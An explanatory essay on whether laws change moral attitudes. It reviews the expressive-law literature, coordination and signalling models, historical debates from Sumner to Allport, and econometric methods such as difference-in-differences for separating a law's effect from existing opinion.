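# Do laws change moral attitudes? The evidence on the expressive function of law

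## What does it mean for a law to change attitudes?

The expressive function of law is a law's effect on attitudes, social norms or behaviour through the message people take from it, rather than through its penalties and rewards. A ban on smoking in bars usually comes with fines, which by themselves will deter some smokers. But the ban may also lead people to think that smoking around others is wrong, or that their neighbours think so. Legal scholars began to study this idea closely in the 1990s. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have since tried to find out how large these effects are and, on some subjects, whether they exist.

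The main difficulty is that legislators often act when opinion is already changing. Bilz and Nadler (2009), in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, illustrate this with Title VII, the part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 that penalises discrimination by employers. Employers may discriminate less because of Title VII, or activists may have won Title VII because society, including employers, had already begun to change its views. Bilz and Nadler raise the same doubt about city ordinances that require people to pick up after their dogs, and they think laws and attitudes probably influence each other. Whether a law has changed attitudes also depends on what counts as a change, and researchers differ on that.

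### Expression and deterrence

In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein (1996) described this function as law "making statements" rather than controlling behaviour directly. He was largely interested in the practical question of how lawmakers might design such statements to change social norms, such as those about taking risks or the proper use of money.

Deterrence controls behaviour directly by attaching penalties to an act. A driver who stops parking on the pavement because of a £70 fine need not think any differently about parking there, and will probably start again if the council lays off its wardens.

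Bilz and Nadler suggest how to tell a moral change from simple obedience, using the example of insider trading (buying or selling shares based on secret information). If a government bans some forms of it and only those forms decline, deterrence alone could explain the drop. But traders might also give up forms that the ban does not cover, such as trading on a secret they happened to overhear, which US federal law does not forbid. That would suggest they had come to see the practice differently. Restraint by traders who were certain that nobody would catch them would suggest the same, as would a new belief that insider trading is unfair even when it harms no one.

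Bilz and Nadler admit that these signs are not conclusive. A trader might avoid legal trades because he fears an investigation or doesn't know how narrow the ban is. They treat such cases as details of how law changes moral perceptions, which seems too generous where fear is the whole explanation, since a frightened trader may not have changed his views. Behaviour outside the ban is useful evidence, but researchers still need to ask people what they think.

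In practice, deterrence and expression are hard to separate. A ten-year sentence frightens people, and it also shows them how seriously legislators take the offence. Expression is easier to isolate in laws with little enforcement. Bilz and Nadler give the example of Israel, where the law forbids any citizen from sexually harassing any other citizen, anywhere. The authorities could hardly enforce such a rule effectively, and Bilz and Nadler think both its supporters and its opponents understood that they were fighting over the moral status of women. How much of law works this way is debatable. The economist Rasmusen, reviewing a sceptical book by Frederick Schauer and a more sympathetic one by Richard McAdams, concluded that coercion seems to dominate law, but that a considerable part of it serves other uses, such as information, coordination and expression.

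### Meaning and effect

Some philosophers of law use the word "expressive" for the attitude a law itself conveys, which no survey could detect. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes argued in 2000 that a law can be wrong because of the attitude it expresses towards people, regardless of its consequences. If a town barred members of a religious minority from an office that none of them had ever wanted, it would wrong them on this view even if nobody lost a job or came to think worse of the minority, because the ordinance would express contempt for them. The councillors need not feel contempt themselves. Anderson and Pildes hold that the ordinance's meaning depends on how it fits into the community's history and practices, so the councillors can be mistaken about it.

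The legal scholar Matthew Adler replied that theories of this kind are unpersuasive, because the meaning of a law carries no moral weight of its own. Someone who thinks that laws should satisfy people's preferences can care a good deal about official statements, but normally only because of their effects. That person would judge the town's ordinance by whether members of the minority heard of it and felt humiliated, or whether their neighbours began to treat them worse. Sunstein leans the same way, arguing that legislators should not enact a legal statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems.

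Research on attitudes concerns a law's effects, and the law's meaning is a poor guide to those. Every lawyer may understand a statute that hardly anyone else has heard of. People may also resent the statute and shift their views in the opposite direction. Data on attitudes could not settle the moral dispute, because Anderson and Pildes's objection would be unaffected by a finding that the ordinance changed nobody's opinion.

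### Behaviour, support, norms and attitudes

Studies of a law's effects may measure any of four things. Behaviour is what people do. Policy support is whether a person favours the law. A perceived norm is what a person believes others do, think or approve of. A personal attitude is what the person thinks or feels about the act or group in question.

Martin, an imaginary smoker, lives in a town that bans smoking in pubs. Before the ban he smokes at the bar every Friday, sees no harm in it, opposes the ban and assumes most of the other regulars agree with him. On the first Friday of the ban he goes outside to smoke because the landlord would otherwise face a fine, so the law has changed his behaviour without changing his opinions.

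By spring he has noticed that his coat no longer stinks and that the pub has not gone bust, and he would now vote to keep the ban. He still thinks there was nothing wrong with smoking at the bar, so only his policy support has changed. Then he goes to a party in a private house, where the ban does not apply, and sees the smokers go out to the garden without being asked. He decides that most people must now disapprove of smoking indoors. He may be wrong, since each smoker may be going out because he thinks the others object, but his perceived norm has changed even though his own view has not.

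Some months later he starts to think about the bar staff, whose health was the reason for the ban, and comes to believe it is wrong to make others breathe smoke. Only then has his personal attitude changed. His behaviour need not change too. He still smokes in his own kitchen with his daughter at the table, though he now feels bad about it. Another smoker might reach the same moral view and still oppose the ban, believing that the state should not settle the matter.

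A survey can detect only the changes its questions cover, and the questions used in research on same-sex marriage vary a good deal. Barclay and Flores (2017), in *Policy Backlash*, measured support for a policy by estimating how many people backed marriage equality in each of the fifty US states. Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Do Laws Shape Attitudes?*, used a European survey question about whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. That is closer to a personal attitude, though a person could agree because they believe in leaving others alone and still dislike gay people. Flores and Barclay, in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, examined both views on same-sex marriage and feelings towards lesbians and gay men. If support for marriage rises but feelings do not change, a study of one can report different results from a study of the other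 without contradicting it.

In models of law's expressive function, as *Expressive Law and File Sharing Norms* (Feldman and Nadler, 2005) describes them, law influences social norms, which in turn influence behaviour. If so, a law could have its full intended effect on behaviour without changing anyone's personal attitudes, as long as people believed that others disapproved of the conduct.

### Four relations between law and opinion

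Flores and Barclay discuss four ways opinion might relate to a new law. Under legitimation, which they call legitimacy, attitudes move towards the law's position because legal status makes the group or practice more acceptable. Under backlash, attitudes move away from the law's position. Under polarisation, as Aksoy and colleagues explain it, the attention around a major law leaves fewer people ambivalent, so approval and disapproval both grow. Under the consensus model, opinion produces the law, and the law does not then change opinion.

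To detect these effects in survey data, a researcher has to compare opinion after the law with the trend before it. Under the consensus model that Barclay and Flores describe in *Backlash, Consensus, or Naturalization*, support that was already rising keeps rising at the same rate. Under naturalisation, their term for a close relative of legitimation, the rise must speed up. Under backlash, support declines, often at a growing pace.

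To illustrate the differences, suppose that support for a policy has been rising by two percentage points a year in every group. When the law passes, support is 50 per cent overall, 70 per cent among the more liberal half of the population and 30 per cent among the more conservative half.

| | Liberal half | Conservative half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the law passes | 70% | 30% | 50% |
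| Five years later, under consensus | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Five years later, under legitimation | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| Five years later, under backlash | 65% | 25% | 45% |
| Five years later, under polarisation | 95% | 25% | 60% |

Overall support rises in every case except backlash, so a rise in support since the law passed is almost worthless as evidence that the law contributed. Consensus and polarisation produce the same total, and only a breakdown by group can distinguish them. The way researchers code answers can also hide polarisation. Aksoy and colleagues used data from the European Social Survey, which offered five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They counted the two agreeing answers as 1 and all the others as 0, so a respondent's shift from neutral to strong disagreement would not change their measure.

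If support went on rising, but by one point a year instead of two, the law might have slowed the change without reversing it, and none of the four labels in the table fits that case well. Barclay and Flores (2017) use "backlash" only for a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion, and they look for it among residents of the state that passed the law. They do not count a hostile statute in another state, since policies of all kinds routinely spread between states. Rice (2013), in a dissertation on gay rights policies in the American states, used a looser definition for legitimation, counting any case in which policy and opinion move in the same direction. Taken literally, that would include a population whose opinion was already moving in that direction before the law passed.

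Different models can also apply to the same law at different times. Consensus may explain why a legislature acted, and legitimation may explain how attitudes changed afterward. Flores and Barclay judged these two models the best fit for their American data, and Aksoy and colleagues concluded that European policies both reflected and affected attitudes.

### Can law lead custom?

Doubts that law can change attitudes go back at least to the sociologist Sumner (1906), in *Folkways*. He used the term folkways for the habits and customs that arise, unplanned, from people's efforts to meet their needs. Folkways become mores when people also judge that the customs serve the welfare of society and press one another to conform. Sumner thought that legislation comes out of the mores and must agree with them to be strong. His example was the American South after the Civil War, where lawmakers had tried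 to control the new relations between black and white Southerners. The only result, he wrote, was the proof "that legislation cannot make mores".

It is a poor proof. Sumner believed that the races had lived "in peace and concord" under slavery, which is reason enough to distrust his account of Southern feeling. He also overlooked much of the law. The federal government had largely stopped enforcing Reconstruction by the late 1870s, and Southern legislatures then spent decades passing segregation statutes. Legislation backed the growing separation that Sumner took for a natural change in custom.

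Later writers shortened Sumner's argument to the slogan that stateways cannot change folkways. In *An American Dilemma*, the Swedish economist Myrdal (1944) attacked the theory as a modern version of the old laissez-faire doctrine, which held that laws that agree with the natural order of society are useless, and laws that conflict with it fail and do a little damage. Myrdal was probably right that the theory suited people who disliked legislation, but that does not make it false, and he did not explain how a statute might alter a custom.

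In 1954, the year the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Nature of Prejudice* that legislation could reduce private prejudice as well as public discrimination. He accepted that no legislature can order people to stop feeling prejudice, but he thought it could stop them from acting on it, and that people who act differently for long enough tend to end up thinking and feeling differently.

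Sumner's view was less absolute than the slogan. A few pages after the passage on the South, he allowed that "slow and long-continued effort" could modify the mores by tiny steps, though never suddenly or in anything essential. In *Law and Social Change*, Ball, Simpson and Ikeda (1962) argued that he meant to specify the conditions under which law could bring about change. On their reading, his central idea was that people can always do what the authorities prescribe but cannot always think or feel as prescribed. Allport could have agreed with that, but he and Sumner differed over what happens after years of changed conduct. Allport expected feelings to follow, while Sumner expected very little unless the change came in minute variations.

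Like Allport half a century earlier, Bilz and Nadler think law can shape moral views, but they spend more effort on when it can. They expect law to influence moral views most where people regard the legal system as legitimate and do not find the new position outrageous. Drunk driving is one of their examples of an act that people did not always think immoral. They expect law to have far less influence on views about abortion or capital punishment, which many people experience as plain facts.

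## How could a law change what people think is right?

In reply to Sumner, Allport argued that people who behave differently for long enough come to feel differently. Researchers have since proposed several other ways a law could change moral judgements, some of which could work on people whose own behaviour never changes. All of them depend on conditions that many laws don't meet.

Suppose a country bans private fireworks, and one of its citizens, Ellen, sets off rockets in her garden every November and sees nothing wrong with it. The ban might persuade her that it is wrong, or it might stop her without changing her opinion.

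### Coordination without a change of mind

Fear of a fine is one reason to comply with a law without being persuaded by it. In *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) offered another, which applies when people care more about avoiding a clash than about getting their own way. For example, two drivers might reach a crossroads at the same moment. If one goes and the other waits, the first gains 3 points and the second gains 1. If both wait, they gain 2 each, and if both go, they crash and gain nothing. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. This game, known as Hawk/Dove or Chicken, has two stable outcomes, one for each driver going first, and the drivers have no way of knowing which to expect.

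Where two roads cross, a Yield sign on one of them settles who goes first. Each driver expects the other to follow the sign, which gives both a reason to follow it. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, McAdams's own example is a one-way sign, which he thinks could work even if there were no penalties and drivers had no respect for the authority that put it up.

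McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, had people play a Hawk/Dove game and gave them messages that highlighted one of the two outcomes. Players tended to reach that outcome, even when they could see that a random mechanical process had picked the message. Deference can't explain this result, because a random process has no authority and no opinion about who ought to give way. Messages from another participant worked significantly better than random ones only when that participant had earned the role on merit.

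The same logic applies to disputes with more at stake than a few seconds at a junction. *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* (Nadler, 2017) gives the example of a "No Smoking" rule, which makes it easier for non-smokers to confront a smoker. The smoker expects this and puts his cigarettes away, though his view of how harmful smoking is may not have changed. Outside the laboratory, he may also be worried about a fine, which is one reason *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler) describes the theory as exceedingly difficult to test there. Good compliance with a law that hardly anyone enforces is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people have changed their moral views.

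### News about what other people think

McAdams also has an "attitudinal theory," in which beliefs do change. Elected politicians have good reason to find out what voters approve of, so a citizen who hears about a new law can infer something about public opinion.

How much a person should infer about public opinion from a new law depends on how closely lawmakers follow that opinion. Suppose Ellen thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that most people favour a fireworks ban. She thinks the legislature would pass one with probability 0.8 if they do and 0.3 if they do not. The chance that most people favour the ban and it passes is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the chance that most people do not favour it and it passes anyway is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the ban passes, she should raise her estimate that most people favour it to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18), or 64 per cent. If the legislature votes it down,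 she should lower her estimate to 16 per cent.

People would learn less about public opinion from the same ban if an industry lobby could have pushed it through against the public's wishes, and they would learn nothing if a court would have imposed it whatever the public thought.

| Who made the law | Chance of a ban if most people favour it | Chance of a ban if they do not | Ellen's estimate afterwards |
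|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature that follows opinion fairly closely | 0.8 | 0.3 | 64% |
| A legislature under heavy lobbying | 0.8 | 0.7 | 43% |
| A court that ignores opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |

Bilz and Nadler (2014), in *Law, Moral Attitudes, and Behavioral Change*, expected referendums to persuade people more than statutes do, and statutes more than court rulings. They knew of little or no research that had directly tested how referendums or statutes affect opinion.

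Some laboratory evidence fits the theory. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) cites an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which people chose how much to contribute to a common pot. A penalty too small to deter free-riders made no difference when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the participants voted it in themselves, largely because the votes led people to expect more from one another. The paper also cites a study of Britain's first Covid lockdown by Galbiati and colleagues. After the government announced the rules, many more respondents believed that most other people approved of such measures.

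Most laws probably teach people much less than this, because most people never hear of them. According to Nadler's *Expressive law and social norms* (2024), people don't know most criminal law rules and assume that the law matches the moral intuitions they already have. People who assume what the law is learn nothing from it about what others think. People who already judged public opinion correctly also learn little from a law.

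### From other people's views to one's own

Ellen now thinks that most people probably favour the ban. She may leave her rockets in the shed so that the neighbours don't think badly of her, and she may stop defending fireworks at work. But like Martin after the party, she may still hold her old view and think that most people are wrong.

In some cases a law could have a large effect through perceived norms because private attitudes had already changed. Nadler describes mid-twentieth-century white Southerners whose support for segregation was fading, but who kept quiet because they thought their neighbours still firmly supported it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A new law that people took as a sign of majority opinion could have shown them that others shared their doubts, and they might then have spoken up. A researcher who watched only their public behaviour would have recorded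 this as a new change in attitude, although the change had happened years before.

In a study that Bénabou and Tirole discuss, Bursztyn and colleagues found that Saudi men greatly underestimated how many other men in their social network approved of wives working outside the home. When the researchers corrected this mistake, more of the men let their own wives work. The study didn't involve a law, and the men need not have changed their own view of working wives.

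Nadler gives two reasons why what most people seem to think might change a person's own view. People who are unsure treat agreement among others as evidence, and people who want to belong to a group tend to adopt its attitudes. In her example, some people may come to believe that discrimination based on sexual orientation is wrong because they take a law against it to reflect the will of the majority.

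But majority opinion can be rather weak evidence of what is right. Suppose Ellen initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that private fireworks are wrong. She thinks a majority would favour a ban with probability 0.6 if they are wrong and 0.35 if they are not, which fits her original estimate of 40 per cent. If she knew that most people favoured the ban, her 20 per cent should rise to 30. If she knew that they did not, it should fall to about 13. After the law passes she is only 64 per cent sure that most people favour the ban, so she should end up at 24 per cent. The law has raised her estimate of majority support by 24 points, but her belief that fireworks are wrong by only four. That belief would not have changed at all if she thought majorities were no guide to right and wrong.

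The wish to belong could change a person's view more than trust in the majority's judgment would, since she may want to fit in whether or not the majority is likely to be right. But it will have little effect on someone with a strong moral conviction, for example about abortion.

### News about harm

Legislators and officials sometimes know more than the public about a danger. A driver who sees double yellow lines on a mountain road can infer that somebody has judged overtaking there too risky, and Nadler thinks a new seatbelt law can inform people about risk similarly. Dharmapala and McAdams argued in 2003 that a legislature's vote can be especially informative because it pools what many members know. They relied on the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority is more reliable than any one voter if the voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101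 such legislators each had a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be right about 84 per cent of the time. But real legislators follow party leaders and listen to the same lobbyists, so a vote of 101 members may contain only a few independent judgements.

News of this kind can change a moral judgement without changing anyone's values. Ellen has always thought it wrong to hurt other people for fun, but she did not know that her rockets gave the veteran two doors down a panic attack every year. If she learns this from the debate over the ban, she may conclude that fireworks are wrong by a standard she already held.

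People can learn what is right from a law only if they are willing to learn it from the state. US cities and states have proposed taxes on sugary drinks dozens of times, usually as a health measure, and nearly every proposal met strong resistance. Nadler thinks this was substantially because people resented official attempts to influence what they drank. Philadelphia's mayor got a tax through in 2016 by presenting it as a way to pay for services such as pre-school education and libraries. The city council then extended it to diet drinks, which made it useless as a warning about sugar, though it could still put people off by raising prices.

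### Bénabou and Tirole's model

Bénabou and Tirole combine news about harm and news about other people in a single model. Each person decides whether to do something that benefits others, such as giving up fireworks. In a slightly simplified form, a person gives them up if

v·e − c + y + Δ ≥ 0.

Here v is how much the person cares about doing good, which varies from person to person, and e is the benefit to others. Their product, v·e, is the person's own moral reason to give up fireworks. The downside of giving them up is c, in this case a duller November. The legal incentive is y, which could be a reward for complying or an avoided fine. The last term, Δ, is the gain in reputation. It equals μ, which measures how much reputation matters, times the difference between the average v of people who comply and the average v of people who do not.

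People who care more than some cutoff v\* will comply. A person at the cutoff is indifferent between complying and not, so v\*·e − c + y + Δ(v\*) = 0.

Suppose that v is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in a town, e is 1, c is 8, μ is 0.4, and there is no fine. With an even spread, the averages for the two groups differ by 5 wherever the cutoff falls, so Δ is 0.4 × 5, or 2. The cutoff is then 8 − 2, or 6, and 40 per cent of the town gives up fireworks. A fine worth 1 point lowers the cutoff to 5, and half the town complies. Without a fine, a ban that convinced people that e was 1.2 would also lower the cutoff to 5, because 1.2 × 5 is 6. Counting rockets would not show whether the fine or the change in belief had caused the drop. But the change in belief would give a resident whose v is 5.5 a stronger moral reason to stop (6.6 instead of 5.5), while the fine would leave that reason unchanged.

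When most people's values bunch in the middle, social pressure is weakest when about half of them comply. Suppose the ten households on a street have levels of public spirit, v, of 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 9. If only the most public-spirited household gives up fireworks, its v is about 4.4 points above the average of the rest, and it earns a good deal of honour. If the top five give them up, the two groups' averages differ by only 2 points, so neighbours can infer little from a household's choice. If every household but the least public-spirited gives them up, the difference is again about 4.4 points, and the one holdout faces stigma. A law that convinced residents that nearly everyone had stopped could therefore increase the pressure on those who hadn't.

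In the model, law is expressive because the government knows something that citizens do not. If the government knows how much harm an act does, a heavy penalty is a believable sign that the harm is large, because large harms would call for heavy penalties even if everyone were fully informed. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that such a government should set tougher penalties than it otherwise would. If instead the government knows how well people behave, a heavy penalty may suggest that they behave badly. A light penalty may then work better, because it implies that only disreputable people break the rule. In both cases, the government has reason to consider what a penalty signals only if penalties are costly. If they cost nothing, it could set whatever penalty produced the right amount of compliance.

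The model includes only one unknown at a time, but real citizens face several at once. Ellen could take a £5,000 fine to mean that fireworks are more dangerous than she realised, or that half the country is ignoring its neighbours' complaints. The first reading would strengthen her moral reason to stop, while the second might weaken the norm. Penalties also can't convey every kind of information. Any government would like people to believe that their neighbours are watching closely. Using a penalty to suggest this would be no harder for a dishonest government than for an honest one, so citizens can't tell from the size of the penalty whether it is true.

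No law in this model makes anybody care more about other people, because each person's v is fixed. Bénabou and Tirole cite other work in which preferences adapt over time, but in their own model a law can change Ellen's personal attitude to fireworks only by changing what she believes about their effects. A change in Δ affects only what she expects others to think of her.

### Trust in the lawmaker

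Ellen might also take the legislature's word that fireworks are wrong. Bilz and Nadler think this depends heavily on who is speaking. They draw on the psychologist Edwin Hollander, who argued that leaders build up credit by meeting their followers' expectations and can then use it to do something unpopular. They suggest that by 1971, when the US Supreme Court approved busing to desegregate schools, it may have used up all its credit on a decade of unpopular rulings in favour of criminal defendants.

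Lawmakers also lose influence when they legislate outside their usual business. More than a hundred American municipalities have declared themselves nuclear-free zones, and a columnist in Iowa mocked Iowa City's $500 fine for bringing in a warhead. Bilz and Nadler know of no study of these ordinances, but they are confident that one would find no effect on attitudes. An unexpected messenger can be more persuasive than a predictable one. Bilz and Nadler think that George Ryan, the Republican governor of Illinois, helped the case against the death penalty more by suspending executions than a Democrat would have.

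The experiments on legitimacy mostly concern obedience. In one by Nadler, people who had read newspaper articles about unjust laws said they were more willing to break other laws, for example by taking office supplies, than people who had read about just ones. In another, by Mullen and Nadler, supporters of abortion rights who read about a legal outcome that violated their convictions were more likely to walk off with a borrowed pen than those who read about one that upheld them. These results show that injustice weakens the motive to comply, but a person can steal a pen in a bad mood without having decided that theft is acceptable. The experiments therefore do not show that a respected legal system can change people's beliefs about what is right.

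Frederick Schauer, the sceptic whose book Rasmusen reviewed, says there is no evidence that people willingly give up their own best judgement for a law they think mistaken. Nadler concedes this is probably true. A doctor who believes in assisted dying but refuses to help a patient die because the law forbids it most likely fears the penalty. But Nadler replies that such conflicts are fairly rare, and that much of law deals with people who have no view and simply want to do things properly, like a small-business owner who wonders whether she needs a licence. This answers Schauer well on compliance but less well on morality, since a licensing rule hardly affects anyone's moral beliefs. Deference to the law seems most likely to change attitudes on new or unfamiliar questions, where people suspect that something may be wrong but have not made up their minds.

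### From personal taste to moral question

Some legal changes put an act into a different moral category. Bilz and Nadler's main example is smoking. When the evidence concerned only smokers' own health, Americans could treat smoking as a private choice, like eating chocolate. Evidence about second-hand smoke gave everybody else grounds to object. It also made restrictions much easier to pass, because many Americans think the state should interfere only to prevent harm to others.

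Once people have moved an act into the new category, their disapproval can spread beyond the harm that justified the move. Cape Elizabeth, Maine, banned town employees from chewing tobacco at work, although this produces no smoke. The town manager told the council that people thought it "a filthy, vile habit". News about harm could not have produced that reaction by itself, since chewing tobacco didn't endanger colleagues.

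Bilz and Nadler see a similar change in attitudes to sexual harassment. Women who worked in offices in the 1960s had to expect a certain amount of "flirtation", and American courts later began to treat harassment as a form of illegal discrimination. In 2012 the Iowa Supreme Court ruled that a dentist had not broken the law when he fired a hygienist because he found her attractive and his wife was jealous. Lawyers could have predicted the decision, but commentators attacked it almost unanimously. The public had evidently come to expect more of employers than the statute required. Bilz and Nadler count this as a success for the law, and they may be right. But feminists also campaigned against harassment during those decades, and the outcry over one ruling can't show how much of the change was due to the law and how much to the campaigning.

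Experiments give cleaner evidence, though there are few of them. The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 entitles many American workers to unpaid leave to care for relatives. Albiston and Correll found that drawing people's attention to the Act influenced how they judged women who took such leave. Bilz and Nadler suggest that people may see the law as a sign of broad agreement about what the leave means, and so rely less on the stereotype that mothers are not committed to their jobs.

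An act changes category only if people believe the claim that it causes harm. Bilz and Nadler point out that almost any behaviour harms somebody if one looks hard enough, so opponents will say that the harm is a pretext for enforcing somebody else's morals. Ellen could accept that her rockets frighten dogs and still suspect that the politicians behind the ban just dislike noisy people.

### Living under the law

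In Allport's account, a law changes conduct first, and attitudes follow. Psychologists usually explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. In an experiment by Brehm, people chose between two products they had rated about equally. Afterwards they liked the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Similarly, after three Novembers without fireworks, Ellen might decide that she never really cared for them and that they were unkind to the neighbours anyway.

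Bilz and Nadler stress that this works only if people see their behaviour as their own choice. A £5,000 fine would fully explain why Ellen's garden is dark, so she would have no need to revise her opinion of fireworks. A £20 fine would explain much less. The penalties that best secure compliance are therefore likely to be the worst at changing attitudes in this way.

Italian law gives employees a paid day off when they donate blood, which leads them to donate about one more time a year. Donors who leave employment lose this benefit but keep donating at almost the same rate. Bilz and Nadler suggest that these donors may have come to see giving blood as morally good, though habit alone would also explain why they continue.

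Bilz and Nadler also mention Maniloff's study of busing in Charlotte, North Carolina, where attitudes softened after parents sent their children to integrated schools and found that the school system did not collapse. They attribute this change to dissonance, but that fits oddly with their own condition, because the parents were under a court order. A simpler explanation is that the parents had predicted a disaster and then saw that it didn't happen.

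Contact between the families may also have helped. Allport thought that contact reduces prejudice when the two groups meet as equals, work towards common goals and have the support of the authorities. A law can provide that support, and it can bring the groups together by opening a school or a workplace to both. It can also lead people to discover that they already know members of the group. If a man can marry his partner without risking his job, colleagues who have worked with him for ten years may learn that he is gay. None of this will happen in a town where the newly protected group does not live, or where people meet only as rivals.

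Contact is only partly an expressive effect, as defined in the previous section. A child who makes a friend at an integrated school may not have taken any message from the court order that put the two in the same classroom. But the man who tells his colleagues about his wedding may well do so because he took the law as a sign that it was safe to tell them.

### Whose approval matters

McAdams's attitudinal theory assumes that people care what most others think. Nadler objects that they care much more about what the groups they belong to think. She cites a study of seatbelts in Turkey, where the law requires drivers to wear them. Drivers' belief that seatbelts save lives did not predict whether they wore one, but their belief that people important to them approved did. The causation could run the other way, since someone who always buckles up may assume that his family approves. Nadler also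 suggests that the drivers might not have perceived this approval without the law and the debate around it, which is plausible, but the study did not measure it.

Group loyalty can also block the other mechanisms. Nadler describes two American groups that tend to reject compulsory childhood vaccination, affluent and educated parents in Malibu and low-income parents in the rural Midwest. The groups have little in common, but parents in each see refusal as normal among people like themselves. They may learn correctly from the vaccination laws what most Americans think without changing their beliefs about what their own friends think. Ellen could be in the same position. If she has belonged to the village bonfire society for twenty years, a vote in the capital may raise her estimate of national opinion to 64 per cent, but it won't change her beliefs about the society's members, because she already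 knows their views.

Groups differ in how much a law threatens them. Nadler thinks tobacco was relatively easy to regulate because people in many different subcultures smoked, so no group had reason to feel singled out. Guns, by contrast, are part of many hunting families' identity, and a proposed restriction can strike them as an insult or even make them more opposed to regulation. Bilz and Nadler report that support for modest measures such as registration has stayed at around three-quarters of Americans since the 1930s, while gun laws have tightened and loosened. In Virginia, opinion on one reform was the same before the legislature voted as it was six months later. These polls measured policy support, so they can't show whether anyone's moral view of guns changed. With three-quarters in favour, most Americans evidently did not regard registration as an attack on their way of life. Nadler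 allows that group loyalties can shift, and that new laws and growing public concern might lead some people who consider themselves pro-gun to support regulation.

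## How can a law's effect be separated from existing opinion?

To know whether a law changed people's views, researchers would need to know what those people would have thought without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate it from evidence such as opinion in places that did not pass the law, or the trend in opinion before it passed.

### Laws that follow opinion

The crudest method is to compare places that have a law with places that do not. Some early studies of same-sex marriage compared countries or American states in this way. In *A review of the effects of legal access to same-sex marriage*, Badgett, Carpenter and colleagues warn that places with permissive marriage laws may also have more liberal values, better-educated voters and other progressive policies. Any of these could make people more accepting of gay couples, regardless of the marriage law.

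In some cases, attitudes plainly came before the law. When Australians voted on same-sex marriage in 2017, there were more votes against it in areas where the transportation of convicts had once left a surplus of men, according to a study cited by Badgett and colleagues. The local attitudes behind those votes apparently originated more than a century before the law.

A law and a change in opinion can also have a common cause. New evidence that second-hand smoke harms bar staff might turn the public against smoking indoors and persuade legislators to ban it in the same year. Disapproval would then rise around the time of the ban, even if the ban itself changed nobody's mind.

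### A worked example

Suppose that several states pass a law protecting a minority, and that pollsters regularly ask people in every state whether they accept that minority.

| | One period before the law | When the law passes | One period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that pass the law | 41% | 50% | 60% |
| Other states | 39% | 45% | 51% |

If acceptance rises by 10 points in states that adopt a law and by 6 points in states that don't, crediting the law with all 10 points would overstate its effect. So would crediting it with a 9-point gap between the two groups in the latest poll, if 5 of those points were already there when the law passed. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by subtracting the change in the other states from the change in the adopting states, which leaves 10 − 6 = 4 points.

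Those 4 points are the law's effect only if the two groups of states would otherwise have made the same gain, which researchers call the parallel-trends assumption. The earlier polls give reason to doubt it. In the period before the law, acceptance rose by 9 points in the adopting states and by 6 elsewhere. If that 3-point difference had continued, the adopting states would have gained 9 points without the law, and the law's effect would be only 1 point.

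Even that correction relies on a guess that the adopters' extra growth would have continued at the same rate without the law. That growth might have slowed as fewer people were left to persuade, which would make the law's effect larger than 1 point, or accelerated, which would make it smaller.

Such unequal trends are likely in the United States. Baldassarri and Park found in *Was There a Culture War?* that Democrats and Republicans have both adopted more progressive views on moral issues, but at different rates, and that Democrats moved early. Heavily Democratic states are therefore likely to pass progressive laws sooner, and opinion in those states was likely changing faster even before the laws passed.

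With many states and years, researchers usually estimate the effect by regression:

y = α + β·Law + δ + μ + ε.

Here y is one respondent's answer, and Law equals 1 if the respondent's state has the law at the time and 0 otherwise. Each state has its own δ, which accounts for its usual level of acceptance, and each year has its own μ, which accounts for changes that affect the whole country. The constant α sets the baseline, β is the estimated effect of the law, and ε covers everything else. Aksoy and colleagues use this kind of comparison to estimate the effects of European relationship laws.

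Researchers can check for unequal trends by estimating the gap between the two groups separately for each period, which is called an event study. In the example, the gap was 2 points, then 5, then 9, or −3, 0 and +4 relative to the gap when the law passed. The −3 is a warning sign because it shows that the gap was already growing before the law. A steady gap before the law would be reassuring, but it would not rule out a campaign that began to change minds in the same month as the vote.

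The method also assumes that people do not respond to a law before it passes. If acceptance starts to rise when legislators announce the bill, the poll on the day it passes already includes part of the effect, and the estimate will be too low. The method further assumes that the law does not affect people in other states. A study by Wittlin found that when one American state enacted a seatbelt law, the effects spilled over into neighbouring states. If acceptance spreads in the same way, it will also rise in the comparison states, and the estimate will again be too low. If the law causes a backlash in those states, the estimate will be too high.

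Pollsters normally interview different people each time, so they can mistake migration for persuasion. If people who accept a minority group move to states that legally protect it, acceptance in those states will rise without anyone changing their mind.

These estimates are also subject to sampling error. If each poll in the table covered 1,000 people, the 4-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The corrected estimate of 1 point would have a margin of about 11 points, because it uses six polls instead of four and counts two of them twice. A study can therefore remove the bias from earlier trends and still not show whether the law helped, did nothing or did harm.

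### When there is nowhere to compare

When the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, it left no state without it to serve as a comparison. In such cases researchers often use an interrupted time series, in which they project the earlier trend forward and check whether later results depart from it. If acceptance had been rising by 2 points a year and stood at 50 per cent when a law passed, the projection for the next three years would be 52, 54 and 56. Results of 55, 57 and 59 would suggest that the law caused a single jump of 3 points, while 53, 56 and 59 would suggest that it made acceptance rise faster, by 3 points a year.

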